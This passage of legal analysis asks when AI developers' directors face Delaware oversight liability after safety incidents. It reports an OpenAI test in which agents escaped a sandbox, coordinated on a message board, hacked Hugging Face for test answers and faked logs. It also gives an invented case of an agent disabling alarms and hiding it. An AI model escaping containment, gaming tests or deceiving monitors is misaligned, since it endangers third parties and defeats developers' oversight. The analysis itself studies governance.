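Some evidence shows that the committee uses its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, cites Kolter's testimony in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and caused other delays by asking for more data. This testimony shows that the committee receives information before releases, but not that it hears about incidents during training and testing. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation of the July 2026 incident. According to Not For Private Gain, the public does not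 know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures to contain models, and there is no public evidence that its part-time members have their own staff.

A shareholder suing on the company's behalf would have to show what the company's directors knew. Kolter is not a company director, but as of September 2026 every other member of the committee was, because he was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's. A court would probably not accept a director's claim to have known about an incident only as a member of the nonprofit's board. The committee members' knowledge would still not count against the company's other directors. Those directors might argue that the committee was their system for monitoring safety, but it is unclear whether a committee of a separate organization would satisfy their own duty.

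The two boards are supposed to overlap slightly less. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not serve on the company's board. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had not yet chosen the second. If that person replaced a company director on the committee, telling the committee about an incident would inform fewer directors whom shareholders could sue.

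OpenAI also agreed that its charter must require directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security issues such as a reported incident. A director at most companies who delayed an investigation to protect a product launch could at least call it a business decision, but an OpenAI director who said that would be admitting to ignoring the charter.

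## When does a weak response to a report become bad faith?

Once directors have read an incident report, they cannot claim that nobody warned them, so a suit against them depends on what they did next. A poor response is not bad faith, and judges have usually dismissed the suit if the directors made some real effort to deal with the danger, even a slow or unsuccessful one. Shareholders have done better when the directors received a specific warning and did nothing, especially a warning that the company was breaking the law.

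Four rulings by Delaware's Court of Chancery show roughly when a weak response becomes bad faith. The court let suits against the directors of Clovis Oncology and AmerisourceBergen go forward, and dismissed suits against the directors of Capital One and NiSource. In each case the directors had heard a good deal about the problem. All four were early rulings on motions to dismiss.

### Clovis: the directors saw the numbers and did nothing

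In 2014 Clovis Oncology had no products on the market. Its most promising drug was Roci, a lung-cancer treatment. It was racing AstraZeneca, which was testing a competing drug, Tagrisso. Doctors and regulators would judge both drugs by their response rate, the share of patients whose tumors shrank by a meaningful amount. Under the rules of Clovis's trial, a patient counted only if a later scan confirmed the shrinkage. Clovis's managers counted unconfirmed cases too, and told investors the rate was about 60%.

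According to the complaint that Slights (2019) allowed to proceed in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, the directors had seen signs for more than a year that the rate included unconfirmed cases. In June 2014, managers gave them a rate of 58% and said it would improve as patients had their second and third scans, which meant that some of the cases had to be unconfirmed. A later slide labeled the rate "Unconfirmed". In December, managers warned that the rate might drop below 50%.

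The directors spent hours discussing Roci at their meetings but apparently never made managers correct the published rate. In July 2015 the whole board signed a prospectus that gave the rate as 60%, and Clovis raised more than $316 million from investors. Four months later the company admitted that the confirmed rate was as low as 28–34%. Its share price immediately fell 70%.

Those hours of discussion showed that the board had a reporting system, which helped the directors. But they also made it harder to believe that the directors had missed the problem, especially since some of them had run drug companies or clinical trials. The directors argued that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had accepted unconfirmed results for interim reports. Slights thought they might eventually prove this, but would not decide the point before anyone had testified.

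An AI developer's directors could also have trouble understanding the technical language in an incident report. A director who used to train models would struggle to claim not to have understood why it matters that a model edited its own logs, though the same claim might be more believable from a director who came from retail.

### AmerisourceBergen: a review without a repair

AmerisourceBergen's directors did somewhat more than Clovis's, but the court still did not dismiss the suit against them. Until 2014, a subsidiary in Alabama filled syringes with drugs for cancer patients. Manufacturers put slightly more of the drug in each vial than a dose requires, and the subsidiary's staff pooled the excess in unsterile conditions to make extra doses. Between 2007 and 2013, staff found visible particles in more than 32,000 syringes. The division responsible pleaded guilty to a federal crime and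 paid $260 million, and the company later announced a $625 million settlement of civil claims.

Glasscock (2020), in *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Chou*, considered each warning the shareholders said the board had ignored.

| Event | What the directors knew | Did it count as a red flag? |
|---|---|---|
| 2006: request for money to expand the syringe plant | They approved it without discussing safety | No, because nothing in the request pointed to a problem |
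| 2008: law firm's review of the company's compliance program | The audit committee heard that the division was poorly integrated into the program | Yes, at least as background to the later warnings |
| 2010: whistleblower suit by Michael Mullen, the division's former chief operating officer | They signed annual reports that disclosed the suit | Yes, and it was the most important one |
| 2012: FDA agents search the plant | Nothing, as far as the complaint showed | No |
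| 2012: subpoena from federal prosecutors | They signed an annual report that disclosed it | Yes |

Managers had fired Mullen after months of complaints and never told the board about the complaints or the firing. But the directors had signed the annual reports, which was enough to suggest that they knew about the suit. If a publicly traded AI developer described an incident in its annual report, shareholders could make the same argument against directors who had never received the incident report.

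The company responded to Mullen's concerns in 2010 by hiring another law firm to review the business. The audit committee told managers to follow up on the firm's recommendations, and a few months later it heard that managers were carrying out all of them. Staff started sampling the air and testing technicians' gloves for bacteria, and the plant kept selling syringes for another three years. But the shareholders alleged that nobody on the committee checked whether managers had carried out the recommendations, and that staff often did nothing further when the tests found bacteria.

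Glasscock looked for "a tangible reaction to" the safety failures, "as opposed to a review of" them, and did not find one. Similarly, the company could give prosecutors every document they subpoenaed without doing anything about the conduct they were investigating. An AI developer could likewise answer all of OES's questions about an incident and leave the model running as before.

The company also hurt the directors' case by withholding the law firm's report as privileged, because the judge could not tell what the lawyers had recommended or whether the changes matched it. After an accident, boards often have lawyers run the investigation so that the findings stay confidential. A board that does this after an AI incident may later find that its best evidence of good faith is a report it doesn't want to disclose.

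The shareholders survived the motion to dismiss, but that did not win them the case. By the time of Traynor (2024), in *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Cencora, Inc.*, they were appealing against the company, since renamed, and a special litigation committee of its board.

### Capital One: bad news that came with a plan

On paper, Capital One's directors received far more warnings than either of these boards. The bank had acquired a business serving check-cashing shops, which money launderers can use to move cash. Federal law requires banks to have controls against money laundering. Between June 2011 and January 2015, committees of the board received at least 25 reports on the subject. Managers rated the risk "low" in 2011 and "high" by early 2013. Prosecutors sent a grand jury subpoena that December. The bank's own auditors twice rated the controls "Inadequate" for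 periods in 2014, and in 2015 a federal regulator found that the bank had failed to adopt an adequate compliance program.

Bouchard (2016), in *Reiter v. Fairbank*, nevertheless dismissed the suit. The directors had received no report that the bank had violated the law or that anyone there had committed fraud. Bouchard called the reports "yellow flags of caution", a phrase Strine echoed in *Marchand* three years later. The reports also explained in detail what managers were doing about the risk. Managers trained staff, appointed a new officer to run the program and, in January 2014, decided to leave the check-cashing business.

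The shareholder argued that the board should have ordered its own check of the bank's compliance. Bouchard accepted that reasonable people could disagree about whether the directors' oversight was good enough, but thought this was a different question from whether they had knowingly let the bank break the law. Allen's original test in *Caremark* required shareholders to show that directors "took no steps in a good faith effort to prevent or remedy" the problem. A board that takes one honest but inadequate step therefore has a good defense.

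If bad news is harmless to directors whenever it comes with a plan, managers can protect them by attaching a plan to everything. AmerisourceBergen's managers said they were carrying out all the lawyers' recommendations, but this did not protect the directors because the company's documents showed no real repair. Capital One's documents described actual changes, and its managers decided to leave the risky business within a year of the rating reaching "high". Capital One's directors had also received no specific accusation of illegality like Mullen's.

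A quarterly report would look much like Capital One's reports if it rated the risk of a model deceiving its developer as "high" and listed the engineers' plans for reducing that risk. An incident report is more specific because it describes something a model has already done. But directors could still rely on *Reiter* if the same board papers set out a believable fix.

### NiSource: a warning about a different danger

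Even a board that ignores a warning will probably not be liable if a different kind of disaster follows. In September 2018, a crew from NiSource, which owned gas companies in several states, was replacing an old gas main in Lawrence, Massachusetts. Sensing lines ran from the old main to the equipment that controlled the gas pressure. The crew disconnected the main without moving these lines to the new one, so the equipment detected a drop in pressure and fed in more gas. The resulting fires and explosions killed an 18-year-old, injured 22 people and damaged 131 buildings.

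Federal investigators blamed the accident partly on poor records, because the construction plans did not show where the sensing lines were. The directors had heard quite a lot about poor records:

- In March 2016, managers told the board's safety committee that poor records were behind 18% of the damage to the Massachusetts company's pipes.
- In 2015 an abandoned gas line that did not appear in company records had exploded in Ohio, causing $9 million in damage. Managers told the board it was an anomaly.
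- The Indiana company admitted 261 safety violations, which included failing to keep accurate maps of its pipes.

McCormick (2022), in *City of Detroit Police and Fire Retirement System v. Hamrock*, accepted that the directors knew of the warnings but dismissed the suit because the complaint did not show that they knew about the particular danger in Massachusetts, where missing records of sensing lines could lead a crew to overload the system with gas. The warnings were "too general or disconnected from the root causes" of the explosions.

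The board had also been introducing a new safety system state by state, and by 2018 it had not reached Massachusetts. McCormick thought it regrettable in hindsight that the directors had not spent more to introduce it everywhere at once, but the law did not require the system, and the timetable for introducing it was a business decision.

This is a demanding standard. The directors knew that bad records could contribute to an explosion and that the records in Massachusetts were bad, and they didn't need engineering expertise to connect the two. But if a general warning about pipes, records or crews were enough, directors could be liable for almost every explosion, because nearly every accident at a gas company involves at least one of these. The shareholders at first argued that earlier explosions were red flags regardless of their cause, but they dropped the argument after the directors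 pointed out how little the explosions had in common.

AmerisourceBergen's directors tried a similar defense without success. They argued that Mullen had accused the company of paying kickbacks and overbilling the government, while the division pleaded guilty to failing to register with the FDA. Glasscock called this separation "artificial" because the accusations and the crime arose from the same practice of collecting and selling leftover drugs.

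The two rulings can be reconciled because the judge in each case gave more weight to what had physically gone wrong than to how the law classified it. AmerisourceBergen's warning and its later losses involved the same conduct at the same plant, though under different laws. NiSource's warning and losses involved the same record-keeping rules, but the companies, equipment and mistakes were different.

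Shareholders also have to match each harm to specific warnings about it. In a 2017 suit against Citigroup's directors over several scandals, the court accepted that a series of failures might help show what the directors were thinking. But Richards Layton's *Oklahoma Firefighters Pension & Retirement System v. Corbat* explains that the court still examined each harm separately, asking whether the directors had known of specific red flags for it and how they had responded.

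### How alike would two AI incidents have to be?

The legal categories of critical safety incident are too broad to show whether two incidents are closely connected. Two incidents could both count as deception of the developer and have no more in common than NiSource's explosions in Ohio and Massachusetts. Closely connected incidents can also fall into different categories. If a model hides a dangerous action from its developer in the spring, and a newer version hides the same action in the summer and people get hurt, the company might report the first as deception and the second as loss of control, even though the connection between them is close.

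Imagine that a developer reports that its coding agent edited the activity logs to conceal that it had switched off a safeguard. Several later events are possible:

- A newer version of the agent edits the logs in the same way and damages a customer's systems. This is the same danger, even though the model and the setting have changed.
- A different model gives engineers false answers about what it has done. The connection is arguable, and would be stronger if the report had traced the first incident to a training method that both models shared.
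- A criminal persuades the agent to write software that shuts down a hospital. This is a different danger, although both events involve the same agent.
- The agent deletes a customer's records by mistake and says so. The earlier report was about concealment, so it would not help.

Shareholders would describe the first incident broadly, as a warning about "deceptive AI", while the directors would describe it narrowly, as a fault in how one version of one agent used one set of logs. A judge who followed *Hamrock* would probably choose a description closer to the directors'.

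AI developers often build new models from older ones and use the same training methods and safeguards for many of them, so a flaw in one model may well be present in the others. In that respect, a family of models is more like Boeing's 737 MAX planes, which all had the same software, than NiSource's gas networks. But engineers can't always explain why a model behaved as it did, and if nobody knows what caused the first incident, it is hard to show that the second had the same cause.

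Even with a close match, shareholders may have to show that a proper response would have prevented the loss. Slights warned Clovis's shareholders in a footnote that this would be difficult, since Roci might have been a drug that did not work. An AI board could argue that no known repair would have stopped the second incident. That argument is weaker if the company could have taken the model out of use. The rules are unsettled, and McCormick left open what kind of causal link the law requires and which side has to prove it.

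### Have judges become less patient with directors?

After *Marchand*, some lawyers thought Delaware courts had become more receptive to oversight claims. Sidley's *Board’s Good-Faith Oversight of “Mission Critical” Risks Insulates Directors from “Caremark” Claim* counted five oversight suits that the courts refused to dismiss in the three years from 2019, and presented the NiSource ruling as a counterpoint. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments* also described the courts as more receptive in recent years.

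The 2026 rulings on workplace sexual misconduct and on the Boeing panel blowout do not seem to have changed what counts as an adequate response. Both are consistent with the older distinction between an imperfect effort and no effort.

### One deception report and four boards

The distinction is easier to see when only the board's conduct varies. In this invented case, a developer uses its own AI agent to run the cooling system in one of its data centers. In February, engineers discover that the agent has been switching off an alarm that kept interrupting its work and editing the logs to hide this from them. The developer also sells the agent to chemical plants, where the same behavior could kill more than 50 people. The developer reports the event to the state as a critical safety incident. In June, a newer model from the same family switches off an alarm at a customer's plant and hides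 it in the same way. A tank bursts and injures 15 workers, and the developer loses $800 million in compensation and canceled contracts.

The ratings below estimate how likely the shareholders would be to survive a motion to dismiss. They are inferences from rulings about other industries.

| What the board did between February and June | Likely claim | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| (a) It never heard about the report | The board had no reporting system | Weak, unless it had almost no way of hearing about incidents |
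| (b) It noted the report and moved on | The directors ignored a red flag | Moderate; strong if the report also revealed a breach of the law |
| (c) It ordered a review and accepted a slow fix | The directors ignored a red flag | Weak |
| (d) It approved wider use against its safety staff's advice | The directors ignored a red flag, or knowingly let the company break the law for profit | Uncertain if the wider use was legal; very strong if the directors knew it was not |

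When FDA agents searched AmerisourceBergen's plant, the press covered the search and quoted the company's spokesperson, but Glasscock would not infer from this that the directors knew about it. The same reasoning would rule out a red-flag claim against directors who were never told of an incident report. Plaintiffs would be left with the claim about the reporting system, or one against an officer who withheld the report in bad faith.

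**(b) The board did not follow up.** The March minutes record in one line that the board noted the report, and the April and May minutes do not mention it. The warning was specific, it concerned the company's main product, and the same thing happened again. This is close to what Clovis's directors did, and to the inaction of Boeing's board after the first 737 MAX crash.

The directors have two reasonable defenses. First, they could say that noting the report was a form of oversight. Skadden's *Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Because of Reporting Systems* (2022) points out that the court in the SolarWinds case treated a cybersecurity briefing to a committee as "an instance of oversight" and not as a red flag. This defense is stronger for a general briefing than for a report that a model has already deceived its engineers. Second, if managers had told the board that they were moving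 the logs out of the agent's reach, the directors could say that they believed the repair was under way, as Capital One's directors did.

The directors' other defense is that nobody had broken the law. The claim against them is only moderately strong because, unlike the directors at Clovis and AmerisourceBergen, they had no warning of a violation. It would be strong if the report had shown that the agent was running without a safeguard that the company's frontier AI framework required.

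**(c) A review and a slow fix.** The board hires outside engineers, who advise in April that the agent should not be able to change its own logs. Managers say the work will take nine months, and the board accepts that schedule. A more careful board might have paid for a faster repair, but NiSource's directors also chose a slow timetable, and the court treated that choice as a business decision.

Different facts could change the result. If managers never started the work and no director asked about it again, the board would look more like AmerisourceBergen's, although four months is a short period from which to prove neglect. The directors would also have a weaker defense if they had refused, without giving a reason, a simple way to protect customers in the meantime that the outside engineers had offered, such as a separate alarm that the agent could not reach.

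**(d) Wider use against advice.** In April the head of safety asks the board to keep the newer model out of chemical plants until the repair is finished. The head of sales says a competitor will win those customers if the company waits. The board votes to go ahead.

This board knew about the danger and exposed more people to it, so most people would probably consider it the worst of the four. But the directors considered the warning, heard arguments on both sides and took a risk, and Delaware judges are reluctant to punish directors for a lawful risk that turned out badly. If another expert had told the board that the danger was small, the claim would probably fail. A judge might find bad faith if the minutes showed that every director accepted the safety staff's assessment and cared only about the sales, but even then the shareholders would be asking for something close to liability for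 a business decision.

The law is much harsher if the directors knew that the wider use was illegal, for example because the company's framework prohibited it until the repair was complete. McCormick contrasted NiSource with Massey Energy, a coal company where an explosion killed 29 miners. Massey had already pleaded guilty to willful safety crimes, and it committed more than 10,600 safety violations in the year before the explosion. In the Massey case, Strine wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers", and that directors cannot be loyal to a company while knowingly making it seek profit by violating the law. A vote to break the framework for the sake of sales would fit that description well, and careful discussion before the vote would not be a defense.

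If the wider use was legal, though, the board that deliberately took the risk may be safer from liability than the board that noted the report and forgot about it. That result is uncomfortable, because the first board's decision put the plant's workers in more danger. It follows because the test is whether directors knowingly abandoned their job, not how much harm they were willing to risk.

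## What did OpenAI's July 2026 incident show about the reporting threshold?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models and data. California officials said OpenAI did not have to report this under SB 53. The break-in could still be a red flag for directors who learned of it, because their duty to respond to an event is separate from the duty to report it to the state.

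The incident would be less useful in a suit over the July break-in itself. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs from May onward, but nothing public so far shows that any director heard about them in time.

### What staff saw before the break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Its researchers had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out by exploiting a flaw in one of OpenAI's internal services. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that, by OpenAI's account, they then targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might be storing the test answers.

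The dates below come mainly from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and CyberScoop, which all drew on the technical report OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date | What happened | Who is said to have known | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Agents start leaving each other notes on an improvised message board, and some reach the public internet | An internal team | Testing continued |
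| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, and responders trace it to agents using the message board to move through the network | On-call staff | Staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| July 8–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its own account | Nothing |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face discloses the breach | The public | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data |
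| July 19–20 | Another internal alert goes off, and OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible | OpenAI's investigators | It prepared to disclose its role |
| July 21 | OpenAI acknowledges its role | The public | It promised stronger safeguards and monitoring |

The attack was large, but nobody was physically injured. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined in. According to Axios, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

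The May observations most closely matched what happened later, since agents were already reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. The June alert may be more damaging for OpenAI because staff considered a warning and decided to carry on, though perhaps that was reasonable given what they knew that day. OpenAI later conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", but that is not an admission that anyone acted in bad faith.

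METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an outside review of the incident in late August, but it did not settle the matter. Mission Local says OpenAI limited the review to June 26 through July 13, which left out the May signs. The reviewers also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI has said it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

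The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI "knew in late May" that models were getting out. The people who knew were members of an internal team who apparently did not alert the executives responsible for security, and OpenAI has not explained why. A shareholder suing over the July break-in would therefore have the same problem as SolarWinds' shareholders, who could show that employees had received a warning but not that directors had. The shareholder could instead argue that OpenAI's board had no system for hearing about escaped agents, but the existence of a safety committee would make that harder.

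### The official view that no report was due

On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of OES, told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. An OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable."

Snow's statement is the best available evidence of how the agency that receives the reports interprets the law. But it is not a court ruling, and the Attorney General, not the agency, decides whether to sue a developer for failing to report. The statement also came before OpenAI published its technical report and before METR reported that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs.

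At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Her remark was about the industry in general and was not a finding that OpenAI had broken the law.

SB 53 covers a model's deception of its developer as well as incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. It exempts only deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Some press accounts made the law sound narrower than it is. KQED reported in July that developers must report only incidents involving injury, death or catastrophic harm, and that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

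### Applying the definition to the incident

Arnold and Llerena (2026) published an analysis of the incident, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, before the end of July. They ruled out the three categories that require actual harm, because the break-in had injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. For the remaining category, deception, they thought some of the conditions might be met but doubted that all of them were.

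**Deception of the developer.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which could count as deceiving OpenAI. But they could also have been using every available means to finish the task without hiding anything. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to conceal their actions.

Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably met the condition that the behavior occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The incident happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI had apparently not planned for its agents to attack a real company.

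They considered **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest condition to meet. An agent that can hack by itself is more dangerous than one that can't, but most improvements in a model's abilities also make it more dangerous. The break-in caused limited financial harm, which is far from mass injury or $1 billion in property damage.

METR's later finding strengthens the case on the first condition. An agent that fakes its own activity logs is hiding something, and the people most likely to read those logs work for its developer. If the agent faked them to get past OpenAI's monitoring, its conduct is hard to describe as merely using all available means.

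The last condition is still in doubt. The case for reporting is that the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, and that the statute's list of catastrophic dangers includes this kind of evasion of the developer's control. The case against is that the agents were trying to get test answers, and that OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards that its public models have. Under the statute, the manner of the deception must also demonstrate the increased risk, so a frightening cyberattack accompanied by minor editing of logs might not qualify. The incident looks closer to the threshold now than it did in July, but OES's reading is still defensible.

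The date of discovery could matter if a court disagreed with OES. If OpenAI "discovered" a critical safety incident when it identified its agents on July 20, it had until August 4 to report. If the faked logs made the incident reportable, OpenAI could argue that its 15 days began only when it learned of them.

Arnold and Llerena also objected that the law requires a report only if a model deceived its developer and the risk increased. A developer often cannot tell whether either happened until it has investigated, and officials would want the report partly to find out.

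### The attorney general's lawsuit

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Its other claim is that OpenAI's dangerous testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with the public's rights or safety.

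Neither claim requires the July incident to have been reportable, and the complaint's caption does not cite SB 53. Bonta could still bring in SB 53 through the Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice, but the state can win without it. A nuisance claim can also lead to a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models, while the main sanction under SB 53 is a fine.

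Bonta wants such an order and wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he considers risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant and the return of money that people and organizations lost (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total penalties are hard to estimate because a court could count violations by incident or by each customer misled.

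The state's main allegations are these:

- OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.
- In the weeks before the attack, it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped.
- It failed to follow its own internal policies, and misled customers and the public about its safeguards.
- It has admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
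- It obstructed the state's investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

No court has ruled on any of this. The dates of the May and June warnings come from OpenAI's report and are not seriously in dispute, but the claim that the company put growth ahead of safety is the state's interpretation. The figure of 80 incidents comes from the state's account of an admission, and it does not show how serious each incident was.

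OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. He said it would keep working with the Attorney General's office. He defended OpenAI's actions after the incident more than its actions in May and June.

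On leadership, the complaint blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability." It names OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company as defendants, but no director or officer. In the opening allegations, "oversight" means supervision of the tests, not the board's conduct. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Bonta's newsletter saying that the company "disregarded red flags", but he used the phrase in its ordinary sense. Delaware's test for red flags would require evidence of what particular directors knew.

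A Delaware shareholder would have to specify whether a sign was "ignored" or "missed", because only ignoring it can be bad faith. The state does not have to make that distinction at this stage.

The alleged breach of internal policies may matter more to shareholders, because it would also violate SB 53 if one of those policies was OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

Four days before the state sued, several nonprofits filed a separate suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI models at several companies have carried out attacks without human direction. These allegations are also unproven.

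### An unreported event can still be a red flag

If OpenAI's agents escaped again next year by a similar route and did much more damage, shareholders suing the directors would have good reasons to cite the July 2026 break-in as a warning. It was serious, it involved the company's main product, and after July 21 the directors could hardly deny knowing about it. According to Axios, OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own test environment. That finding would help link the two incidents even if the later one involved a newer model, because both models might have learned the same behavior.

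In a red-flag claim against OpenAI's directors, a Delaware court would ask whether they knew of a danger that clearly called for action and consciously did nothing. The directors could not answer that by saying that the company had not been required to report the July incident. The question put to OES was whether the event fitted a statutory definition. The red-flag claim against Boeing's directors did not depend on a state incident report either.

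Authorities can also warn directors outside SB 53. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI, arguing that the incident showed that the company had failed to test its technology responsibly. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that state's participation. On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena. California's lawsuit then accused the company of breaking the law. A federal subpoena was among the red flags in the AmerisourceBergen case. OpenAI's directors would also find it hard to deny knowing about a lawsuit by their own state's attorney general.

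The lack of a reporting duty helps directors in two ways. It removes one possible violation of law from the case, which matters because Delaware courts look for lawbreaking. It could also help directors argue that they made an honest mistake. If lawyers had told the board that an escape was not reportable, and the board had sincerely taken this to mean that it was minor, the directors might not have acted in bad faith. That defense would be much weaker if the same briefing had described 700 agents attacking another company.

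Shareholders might instead try to find a violation of computer-crime law. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told KQED that the break-in would probably have been a crime under federal hacking law if a foreign state had done it intentionally. OpenAI says it never told its agents to attack Hugging Face, and without intent, the break-in would be hard to treat as the company's crime.

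OpenAI's actions after July also favor its directors. The company paused some work on its upcoming Astra model and delayed the release, let outsiders investigate part of the incident, and strengthened its controls. Delaware courts have dismissed suits against boards that did less. Shareholders would have a better case if they could show that the directors later learned the new controls were failing and did nothing.

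They would also need to check when each incident happened, not only when it became public. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website, but Mission Local says the hijacking took place in May, so the directors could not have caused it by ignoring the July break-in.

A disclosure from October may be more useful. Boone reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had discovered that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The exemption for evaluations would probably not apply, because OpenAI was using those agents for work rather than testing them. If an agent had actually deceived OpenAI in this way, and the deception had shown a materially greater catastrophic risk, the company would have had to report it. Even without those facts, directors who heard that agents could disable monitoring would have good reason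 to ask whether the July repairs were enough.

### Does a high threshold help boards?

One argument for a high threshold is that directors have little time and cannot study every odd thing a model does. If the 80 losses of control that the state alleges had all happened in one year, a board that met eight times would have had an average of ten to consider per meeting. Directors who receive that many reports may stop reading them carefully. On this view, the legislature has helped boards by identifying the few events that deserve their attention.

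A critical safety incident is almost certainly important enough for the board to hear about, but many important events are not critical safety incidents. Three of the four categories require harm to have already occurred, which is partly a matter of luck. A developer would have to report a warehouse robot that escaped control and broke one worker's arm, but OES thought that no report was due when hundreds of agents broke into another company. A board that heard only about reportable incidents would not learn of that cyberattack.

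Such a board would also have missed the signs in May and June, when a warning could still have made a difference. Those signs showed that the sandbox did not work, so they would have been worth knowing about even if the agents had never attacked anyone.

Directors therefore need a lower threshold of their own. Arnold and Llerena suggest that reporting should depend on how much people can learn about the risks from an event. They would include surprising events, signs of advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. They were writing about reports to the government, but a board could use the same test. It could ask managers to group minor incidents by cause, and to report at once when agents get past a control that the company relies on. Directors would then hear about the May escape without receiving 80 separate papers.

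A lower internal threshold creates more warnings that shareholders can later cite. But it also gives the directors who receive them a chance to respond, and responding is usually their best defense.

### What is law and what is only proposed

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on August 21, a month after acknowledging its role in the break-in. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. The company also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements.

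OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and it has a commercial interest in the change. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, warned that the extra costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he also thought the rules might be necessary. Whatever its motives, OpenAI has told the state that the existing rules are too weak, so it would be in an awkward position if its directors later said they had relied on those rules to identify dangerous events.

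State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the July incident. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong, though he has since supported going further.

On November 18, two days after California sued OpenAI, Governor Newsom recommended wider incident reporting, baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and release. None of this is law yet. Newsom has already signed two related bills. SB 813 creates a framework for organizations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Neither bill widens the duty to report, so an incident like the one in July would probably still fall below the threshold.

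For directors, the proposed safety standards could matter more than wider reporting. Requiring developers to report every sandbox escape would inform the state of more escapes, but managers could still keep the reports from the board unless the new law said otherwise. Binding standards for containing models would give shareholders safety rules that they could accuse the company of breaking, which SB 53 mostly lacks.

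## How could shareholders obtain a confidential report and sue on it?

Shareholders cannot get an incident report from the state, but they may be able to get it from the company. Delaware law lets them inspect certain company records, including papers the board used to make a decision. Since 2025 it has been harder for them to get emails, or documents that managers never sent to the board.

The invented developer whose agent switched off alarms reported the February deception to the state. In June a newer model did the same thing at a chemical plant, where a tank burst and injured 15 workers, and the company lost $800 million. Suppose the developer is a Delaware corporation with publicly traded shares. A longtime shareholder reads about the accident and suspects that the directors had some warning, but has never heard of the February report.

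### What the state will release

SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request documents from state agencies. It also exempts reports from employees, as well as developers' assessments of the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. New York's RAISE Act has a similar exemption for incident reports, which still applies if the state office forwards a report to another agency.

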